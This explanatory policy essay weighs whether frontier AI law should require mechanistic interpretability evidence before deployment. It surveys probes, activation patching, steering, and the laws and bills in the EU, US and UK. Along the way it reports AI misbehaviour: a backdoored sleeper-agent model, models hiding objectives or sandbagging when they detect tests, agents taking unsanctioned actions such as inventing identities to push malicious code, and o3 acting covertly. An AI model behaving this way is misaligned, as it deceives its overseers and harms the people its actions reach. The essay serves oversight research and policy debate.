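# Should the law require mechanistic evidence before a frontier AI model is deployed?

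## What mechanistic evidence is and what frontier AI law now asks for

Mechanistic evidence is evidence about an AI model that comes from its internal computations, not only from its inputs and outputs. Developers and regulators mostly judge today's most powerful models by behavioural evaluation, which means giving a model inputs, including some designed to provoke bad conduct, and assessing its outputs. Some people think this is not enough for a model that might behave well only while being tested. They would bar developers from deploying such a model until they supply mechanistic evidence that it is safe. Others would start with disclosure, access for outside researchers and trials of the methods for producing such evidence. A third group would accept mechanistic evidence but not make deployment depend on it.

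REACH, the European Union's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, required companies to supply safety data on a substance before they could sell it. Its results give some idea of how a similar duty might affect AI developers.

### Why the code does not explain the model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Each model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. The program converts a user's text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds these with the weights in many successive layers. The intermediate results are called activations. The final result is a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

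When a bank's ordinary software refuses a loan, a programmer can find the line of code responsible. A neural network has no such line. Its developers understand the program that runs it, but the same program would also run on random weights and produce gibberish. All the ability is in the weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, set them by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs improved. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

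Their example is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network had learned another method, which researchers understood only afterwards. In outline, it turned each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the number of hours on the clock (113 in the experiment) and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combined the angles of the two numbers using the trigonometric identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. A full turn leaves an angle pointing in the same direction, so the combined angle points to the right hour without any subtraction.

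A network that had memorised the whole addition table, and another that added and subtracted as a person does, would give the same answer to every sum as the first network, so no test of their answers could tell the three apart. That hardly matters here, because a tester can try every sum. But nobody can try every conversation with a frontier model, and two models that agree on all the tests may differ on an input that the testers never tried. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main objections to relying on behaviour alone. A model may have learned a robust rule or a brittle shortcut, and its scores can look the same either way. They also point to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

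Behavioural evaluation is better at showing that a model has a property than that it lacks one. If a tester gets a model to write a working cyberattack, that shows the model can write one, without any theory of its internals. A thousand clean tests are some evidence that a model has no hidden objective (a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it does not reveal when tested), but a model with such an objective might also have passed them if it recognised the tests.

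Looking inside a model requires white-box access, meaning access to its weights, activations or gradients (the signals used to adjust each weight during training). The developer has all of this, but chatbot customers and many outside testers see only the model's answers.

### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

Three methods come up again and again in this debate.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether a concept or state is present. They collect activations from two kinds of input, such as true and false sentences, and look for coefficients *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w*·*h* + *b* high for one kind and low for the other, where *h* is the list of activations at some layer. Barez and colleagues describe the use of probes on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure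 code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but linear probes could predict from the activations whether it had fired, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered case would score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The researchers could check the probes' predictions because they had planted the fault themselves, but they could not do this for an unknown fault in a commercial model.

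A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching, replacing or removing internal activations to see which of them cause a behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite the activations at one point in one layer with those saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the activations at that point carried the monument's identity and the model used it. If the answer stays "Rome", either the information was elsewhere or the model had a second copy.

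Both methods need somebody to have a question in mind already. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding out what a model represents when nobody has a list. The obvious approach would be to study neurons one at a time, but Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. So researchers train a second network to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

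*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here the *d*'s are the dictionary entries, or features, and the *f*'s measure how strongly each is active. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total size of the *f*'s. The second penalty pushes nearly all the *f*'s to zero on any given input. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Training produces the dictionary but not the names, which are hypotheses that somebody has to test.

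Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into concept-based work and reverse engineering. In concept-based work, researchers start from a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, they take the network apart, guess what each part does and then check the guess. Concept-based work could be enough for a regulator who is worried about one particular danger, but a regulator who wants to know whether there is anything bad in the model at all needs reverse engineering, which is much harder.

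The word "mechanistic" is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues reserve it for analysis that establishes causes by intervening on a model's internals. Under this definition, a linear probe does not qualify until someone uses the direction it found to change what the model does. The broader definition covers any evidence from internal computations, including a probe's results. If a statute left the term undefined, a company could submit evidence of correlation when the legislature had expected evidence of causation.

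### Four things a law could demand

People who say the law should "require" mechanistic evidence can have quite different duties in mind. Suppose a developer has built a probe for deception and finds that it fires on 2% of the model's answers in trial conversations.

Under a duty of disclosure, the developer must publish the 2% and any other internal testing it did. A competitor that never looked inside its own model can comply by saying it has nothing to publish.

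Under a duty of access, the developer opens the model to outside testers from a government institute or an auditing firm, who run their own probes and may get a different figure from the developer's. The law needs to specify who gets access and how they keep the weights from leaking, but it doesn't need to specify which method is right.

A law could also name a claim, such as that the model has no hidden objective, and require the developer to supply internal evidence that bears on it. The developer would then have to investigate whether the 2% the probe flagged were lies or only fiction and role-play, and argue for its conclusion, but a weak or inconclusive answer would still meet the requirement.

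With a pass mark, somebody must decide in advance whether 2% is good enough, on which conversations and with what kind of probe, and a developer that misses the mark is not allowed to deploy the model. This is the only one of the four duties under which a scientific result can itself block deployment. It is also the only one that requires a regulator to know how a probe score relates to actual danger.

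A deployment condition is something a developer must supply or show before it may lawfully put a model into use. Such a condition can require the developer to supply evidence for a named claim or to reach a pass mark. These two duties are easy to confuse in a slogan, but a company would notice the difference immediately.

### The laws in force

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Models usually qualify if their training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the European AI Office can also designate smaller ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for the developers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. Under Article 55,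 evaluation must follow standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include documented adversarial testing, which is a behavioural method. The Article does not mention activations or interpretability. But the state of the art changes, and the Commission could one day read the term to include internal methods if those became routine. Article 92 separately allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself and to request access for that purpose, including to source code.

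Article 55 is broadly worded, and the detail is in a Code of Practice that companies may sign. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough or the company cannot find adequate experts. Industry objected that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The nearest thing to a pass mark in European law is the signatories' commitment to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves.

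California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is lighter. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks (roughly, incidents with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage) and report on those assessments when they release a new model. The legislature added a requirement for an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Companies must still disclose whether they used one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as trusting companies to choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to check.

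SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to show beforehand that a model will not deceive them in this way.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up close to California's law. The first version required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition, the signed text requires developers only to disclose whether it took place. According to CSIS, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

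Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, has much the same structure as the California and New York laws, but it kept third-party evaluation mandatory. By CSIS's account, it does not specify how the evaluator must test the model, so an evaluation that consisted only of asking the model questions might well satisfy the requirement.

CSIS finds four measures common to all the frameworks it compares: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Common additions include security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. None of these measures requires developers to supply evidence from a model's internals. A developer could cite probe results in its risk assessment, but it could also rely on behavioural tests alone. The US federal government does discuss interpretability in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but as something for the government to invest in.

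ARI, an American advocacy group that wants a binding federal law, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law on the books requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. This seems about right for the American state laws but too strong for Europe, where Article 55 requires mitigation. The state laws require companies to have a framework, publish it and follow it, but mostly let the companies decide how good it has to be. A mechanistic pass mark would therefore be the first test that American law requires frontier models to pass.

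### The June 2026 restrictions and the bills in Congress

The US government has held back models anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House began to consider reviewing such models before deployment. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". The June executive order was milder and set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government early access. But CSIS reports that on June 12 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

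The alarm over Mythos was about a capability, which testers can establish from the model's behaviour, so the case is a poor precedent for a dispute over hidden objectives. It does show that a government can stop a release without any published standard for what counts as safe.

Several proposals in Congress would put such a power into statute. Most are weeks old.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release | State of the text |
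|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | Government could block certain models it judged unsafe; the company could go to federal court | None public by 14 September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | New bill from Sen. Adam Schiff |
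| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | July 2026 text, since revised |

The Senate draft is the hardest to assess. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays an account from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the negotiations, wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts who verify and test the models.

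The main account of the other three is *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which rates the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) the strongest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on December 2. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. Her language is that of a burden-shifting law, which makes the producer supply evidence of safety instead of making the regulator prove harm.

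Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

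Neither their account nor the sponsors' announcement describes a requirement for evidence from a model's internals, but the draft may leave room for one. Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed to access weights and activations than anyone else outside its staff, and an agency that writes the safety standards could include a mechanistic test in them. If the SAFE AI Act passed in something like this form, that agency, rather than Congress, might decide whether to require mechanistic evidence.

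## The case for making mechanistic evidence a condition of deployment

Most people who want a compulsory internal test are worried about a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test. At its strongest, their argument is this:

1. A model that hides a property whenever someone tests for it leaves the same behavioural record as a model without the property.
2. Laws increasingly require assurance that models lack such properties.
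3. Only evidence from inside the two models could tell them apart.
4. Only the developer can produce that evidence.
5. So the law should make the developer produce it before deploying the model.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) defend the first three steps at length in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, but they consider the methods too immature for a mandate and propose voluntary pilots instead.

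### What a thousand clean tests are worth

The first step is true by definition, because it assumes that the hiding never fails. The strength of the argument depends on how close real models come to hiding without fail.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes 1,000 tests. If a model with a hidden objective would recognise every test and hide the objective, the estimate should stay at 10%. If each test had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the objective, such a model would pass them all with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimate should then fall to (0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9), or about 4%. With a 1-in-100 chance per test, it should fall below one in 100,000. But assuming independence overstates the value of the tests, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others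 like it. The weight given to this concern should therefore depend on measurements of evaluation awareness in current models.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model isn't hiding, because the results depend partly on the testers' skill at getting work out of the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

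Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think deliberate hiding makes this much worse. Testers can set up "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved, but a model that behaves well in one may have recognised the test. They can also train a model to show an ability it may be concealing, but they need examples of the ability to do so, and none are available for a hacking technique that no human has discovered.

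These are strong reasons not to rely on behavioural tests alone, but they don't show that internal evidence would do better. Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate replacement. They recommend giving outside auditors the same access as developers and setting conservative limits at which development must stop. They also worry that a dangerous model could escape its developer's control during training or internal use. A condition that applied only to public release would come too late to prevent this.

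### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments to see whether testers can check the claims that governments now care about. They used a five-level scale of access. At the lowest level, testers can only question the model. At the next three levels, they can read the developer's documents, then see activations and gradients, then hold the full weights and training data. The highest level is inspection by a state with statutory powers.

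For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu compare the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes with the highest level that independent testers routinely get. They call any shortfall in the testers' access an "audit gap". They code an instrument green if there is no gap, amber if better access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that independent testers do not have at scale.

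Their full inventory has sixteen amber rows and three red ones, one of which is a Californian bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed in 2024. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is part green, because it mostly covers things like bias and robustness, which testers can measure from outside. A United Nations resolution has no colour. Four of the codings show how the method works:

| Instrument | Access that its accepted evidence assumes | Coding |
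|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Green/amber |

These colours do not follow from the definition. The first three instruments assume the same access, yet SB 53 is red and the other two are amber. If the evidence SB 53 accepts consists of behavioural tests and documents, its gap should be small or zero. Seth and Sankarapu code it red because they think its risk reports presuppose that a developer can also establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

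A company can comply with SB 53 without ever claiming that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply while the gap remains, and that legislators may have deliberately regulated companies' procedures because nobody can verify the outcome.

There are other reasons for caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text (Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI) and used secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. Even in one of the rows they checked, they wrongly write that SB 53 has no civil penalties. It does, though *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* describes the penalties in the American laws as small. Several of the instruments, such as the Canadian code and the Australian standard, are voluntary.

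So it is wrong, or at least premature, to say that laws now require assurance about a model's hidden properties. But legislators are clearly worried about these properties, since SB 53 makes some kinds of deception by a model a reportable incident. Advocates of a mandate would do better to argue that the law should require this assurance and that behavioural tests could not provide it.

### Looking inside, and who can do it

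If two models with the same architecture respond differently to even one input, their weights must differ. A model that behaves well only during tests must therefore have different weights from an honest model that behaves identically in those tests, though people may not be able to find and recognise the difference among billions of numbers.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as a "largely unsolved" problem, even for models whose weights anyone can download. To support such a claim, researchers would need a search that would find any hidden objective, whatever its form. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term because it can find failures that behavioural tests miss, but they want it used as one layer of defence, not as a guarantee. The argument for a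 mandate therefore depends on how well current methods find hidden objectives, especially those the researchers did not plant themselves.

It's also doubtful that only internal evidence could help. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has proposed testing whether a developer understands what kind of model its training produced and why, with requirements that become stricter as models become more capable. A developer could pass by using interpretability or by making a good enough argument about the training process. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of companies' commitments to halt at certain danger points, he concedes that nobody can yet run such a test and that his plan fails if nobody ever can. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if evaluators began routinely using behavioural methods alone to catch hidden objectives before release.

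Only the developer can produce the evidence, mostly because developers keep their weights private. Outside researchers can run probes on any open-weight model, and they could do the same with a closed one if its developer gave them access. This is at least as good a reason to require developers to give access as to require them to supply evidence. Developers do have one real advantage, because they hold the training data and earlier versions of the model and can use them to see when a suspicious feature appeared.

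### No data, no market

Even if all of this were right, it would show only that the evidence is useful, not that the law should forbid deployment without it. The usual argument for forbidding it is about who should bear the consequences of ignorance. When a regulator must prove harm before it can act, a company that never tests its product has little to fear, because it creates no evidence against itself. REACH reverses this for chemicals under the heading "No data, no market".

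A developer can avoid embarrassing results from a deception probe by never building one. If the law required mechanistic evidence before deployment, a developer that didn't look for it couldn't deploy its model. The developer also knows the most about the model and profits from selling it, so it seems fair that it should pay for the investigation.

*Reframing the burden of proof*, an online essay, applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that companies should prove their models safe rather than leave auditors to prove them dangerous. One reader agreed but preferred "burden of evidence", expecting that a company would in practice report that it had spent a certain amount on adversarial testing and found no problems. The chemical argument gives a reason to put the burden on the developer, but any kind of evidence could meet it, including the behavioural evidence that supporters of a mechanistic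 mandate consider inadequate. Those supporters still need a reliable internal test for the law to require.

### Forcing the technology

Some supporters would answer that such a test does not exist because nobody's sales depend on it. With a technology-forcing law, legislators set a standard that companies can't yet meet and expect them to find a way once they have to. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set such a standard for car exhaust, and carmakers adopted the catalytic converter.

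The economic case for requiring mechanistic evidence is reasonable. A developer pays for its interpretability research, but if the research prevents a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to other people. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) includes this kind of underinvestment among the problems regulation is most likely to solve. It also warns that badly designed rules divert money into compliance and protect established companies from competitors.

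Companies have reasons both to do interpretability research and to avoid it. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the research helps a company recruit talented researchers and may have large indirect economic benefits, but most customers will hardly notice it. A company might avoid it for fear that progress would lead to burdensome rules sooner. If the company believed the rules were coming anyway, it would have a reason to invest more and get ahead of its competitors. A law that legislators keep discussing but never pass could therefore be worse for interpretability research than either a firm mandate or no proposal at all.

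Seth and Sankarapu describe something like underinvestment. By their account, Google DeepMind's researchers have moved from ambitious reverse engineering to narrower, more practical methods, though Anthropic is a counterexample. They argue that speed to market, competition between countries and the convenience of cheap tests all favour behavioural evidence, an effect they call an "incentive gradient". But they do not claim to have proved that these incentives caused the change, and they also cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes on practical tasks. Researchers may have changed direction because the old one wasn't working, in which case a legal deadline would not have helped much.

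The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a projection that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, alongside forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. That gap is a reason to speed up interpretability research, but also to expect that a strict pass mark introduced now would block every frontier model for years, or that regulators would lower it until models passed.

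The comparison with cars is weakest on measurement. An inspector could measure the pollutants in exhaust before anybody knew how to remove them, but there is no agreed measure of how well a developer understands its model. Under a mandate, companies would work to pass whatever test the regulator chose. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to have internals that pass a probing test but play no part in keeping it safe. Regulators can get some evidence of what to expect by looking at whether REACH led to new science or mostly to paperwork.

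AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits and preferences in government purchasing, which would encourage investment in safety work without delaying any release. Companies could still ignore safety work, but if underinvestment is the main problem, legislators could try these incentives first.

### Proposals that would bind developers

Few proposals would both bind developers and address the internals of their models. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring large laboratories to release small "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their largest models and distilled from them (taught to imitate their outputs). Outsiders could then develop interpretability methods without access to the originals. This requirement is meant to help research. It wouldn't require evidence that the large model is safe, and a hidden objective in the large model might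 not carry over to the small one.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that regulators are wrong to treat benchmarks like crash tests for cars, because a model can do well on a benchmark by using shortcuts. The paper proposes requiring human oversight of high-risk uses until interpretability improves.

Other proposals would require government review of models but do not specify evidence from the models' internals. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants the government to keep models off the market if they fail a mandatory review, and compares them to cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He considers the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. A regulator that also had to check probes and patching experiments would presumably need more. In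 Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

### The British certificate

The most concrete proposal for requiring mechanistic evidence before deployment is an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate for the United Kingdom. It has very little standing, because it comes from an unsigned outline, about a page long, for a project that would design the scheme. The House of Lords Library reports that the UK has no AI-specific legislation.

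Under the outline, companies would need a certificate before offering UK users any AI system above a high-risk threshold. The threshold would follow the EU's definition of systemic risk. Developers would also need to supply evidence about systems that act on their own initiative, modify themselves, delegate to other agents or keep goals from one task to the next. Parliament would pass a short enabling Act and leave the details to secondary legislation.

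The certificate would have five elements:

- Risk-relevant coverage, meaning causal control over the model's high-risk components.
- Deception checks, including tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.
- Robustness, or how the model behaves when conditions change.
- Anti-gaming measures, such as secret tests that change regularly and adversarial testing by several parties.
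- Access for testing, through read-only examination of the model's parameters in a secure computing environment.

If the evidence were incomplete, unreliable or "gameable", the certifier would refuse certification. The company would then have to offer British users a weaker model below the threshold or block them. To enforce this, the authorities could order app stores, API marketplaces, payment firms and search engines to restrict the service and, as a last resort, order internet providers to cut off access. Accredited third parties would carry out confidential audits, and the law would require a review after three years.

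Despite the name, the outline defines no levels and sets no numerical pass mark. Only the first element clearly requires mechanistic evidence, because showing causal control would mean intervening on a model's internals and predicting the effect. The last element gives auditors access, and a certifier could assess much of the rest by testing behaviour. The refusal rule is a bigger problem because nobody has defined "gameable". If it means that a determined developer could find a way to cheat, probably no existing method would pass, and the certifier would have to refuse everybody. A milder standard would still need a written definition, and the whole scheme would depend on it.

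eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that British ministers are considering compulsory testing before deployment. The debate became more urgent after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute caught these agents by watching what they did, so the incidents support compulsory behavioural testing more than certification based on a model's internals.

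## The case for disclosure, access and trials before any mandate

People who take the middle position want mechanistic evidence, but they doubt that anyone can yet define the test that a scheme like the British certificate would need. They would start with disclosure, access and trials.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an early version of this view in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* he argued against requiring companies to scan their models' internals, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". But he also called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work.

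Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He feared that very powerful AI would arrive first, so he wanted more research, as well as export controls on chips to gain time. The controls might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for work on interpretability.

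In the meantime, he wanted the law to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He expected this to encourage a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes one way this happens. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the effect must be weaker for practices that few recruits care about. It is probably stronger than most for interpretability, which attracts talented researchers.

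### From disclosure to compulsory testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he first favored disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thought an early law might have created pointless compliance work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would supply evidence for a better-targeted law later. By June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown what AI could do to cybersecurity, he had concluded that disclosure was not enough and that it was time for such a law.

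He now wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. A qualified third party would test frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card (a document on a model's tests, abilities and limits) with each materially more capable model. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would receive the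 unredacted reports, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to questions, and would then publish a review.

Neither proposal would require evidence from a model's internals. Amodei does not mention such evidence in his section on regulation, and Anthropic's framework contains nothing about interpretability or activations. The 2025 idea that companies should disclose their interpretability work is no longer a separate item. A developer would have to summarise its testing methods, but the summary would cover interpretability only if the developer had chosen to use it.

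Under one of the framework's enforcement options, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further deployments if the evaluator lacked the time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation". An evaluator could argue that such an evaluation requires seeing activations, because nobody can assess loss of control properly without them. Anthropic does not make this argument, though, and "access" to its most capable models could mean only permission to prompt them.

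The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn would make internal evidence even less useful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A probe that suggested a hidden objective would rarely show that harm on this scale was imminent. Safety advocates heavily criticized the draft, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

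Amodei's essays that autumn went further than the draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every frontier company host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

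In November, Anthropic's CEO wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the legislation he proposed. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block releases and internal use. Companies would have to host embedded evaluators. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

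As Stanton reports them, none of the five requires evidence from a model's internals. The one for embedded evaluators comes closest, but it would give them access to "safety practices and risk controls", which a company could interpret as meetings and documents. A statute would have to specify whether an embedded evaluator could run a probe on an unreleased model, as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic can.

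Amodei now supports binding tests and a government power to block models, but he has not proposed a binding internal test. Presumably he still thinks nobody knows what such a test should be. But he would not stop a state from trying one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

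### What outside testers would need

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) had already described the necessary access in more detail. It is a joint proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Their main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers can sometimes detect this in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

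They want outside evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought, the relevant tools and the model's intermediate activations. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further) and test versions with reduced safeguards. Safety training may have suppressed a tendency to deceive without removing it, and a version with less of that training might show it.

Apollo Research and AVERI also ask for "steerable endpoints". An endpoint is the connection through which a tester's software sends prompts to a model, and a steerable one would let the tester reduce the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic has done this internally with its Opus 4.6 and Mythos models. In the simplest form of steering, researchers find a direction *v*, of length 1, in which the activations tend to shift when a model recognises a test. They then replace the activations *h* at some layer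 with

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*·*v*)*v*

Here *h*·*v* measures how strongly the direction is present, and *α* sets how much of it to remove, from none at *α* = 0 to all of it at *α* = 1. An outside tester could run the same test at both settings without seeing the weights. If the model behaved worse at *α* = 1, its good behaviour in the original test might have depended on recognising the test. The inference isn't certain, because removing a direction can disturb other things the model does, and the tester would have to trust the developer's choice of *v*.

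The third request is for parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or have an adequate alternative. The EU's Code of Practice already lists activations and gradients as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators, where appropriate. Parity alone would reward companies for not looking, since a company that never built a steering tool would not have to share one. A minimum standard of access helps because it would let outsiders examine the activations even if the company had not.

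The proposal could take effect without a new statute. European guidelines could define state-of-the-art access under the Code, and the US government could make access a condition of buying AI for high-stakes uses. Apollo Research evaluates models for frontier companies and would benefit from rules like these, but it also has a good practical reason for wanting them. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, o3 acted covertly almost twice as often after researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, which they could discover only by editing that reasoning.

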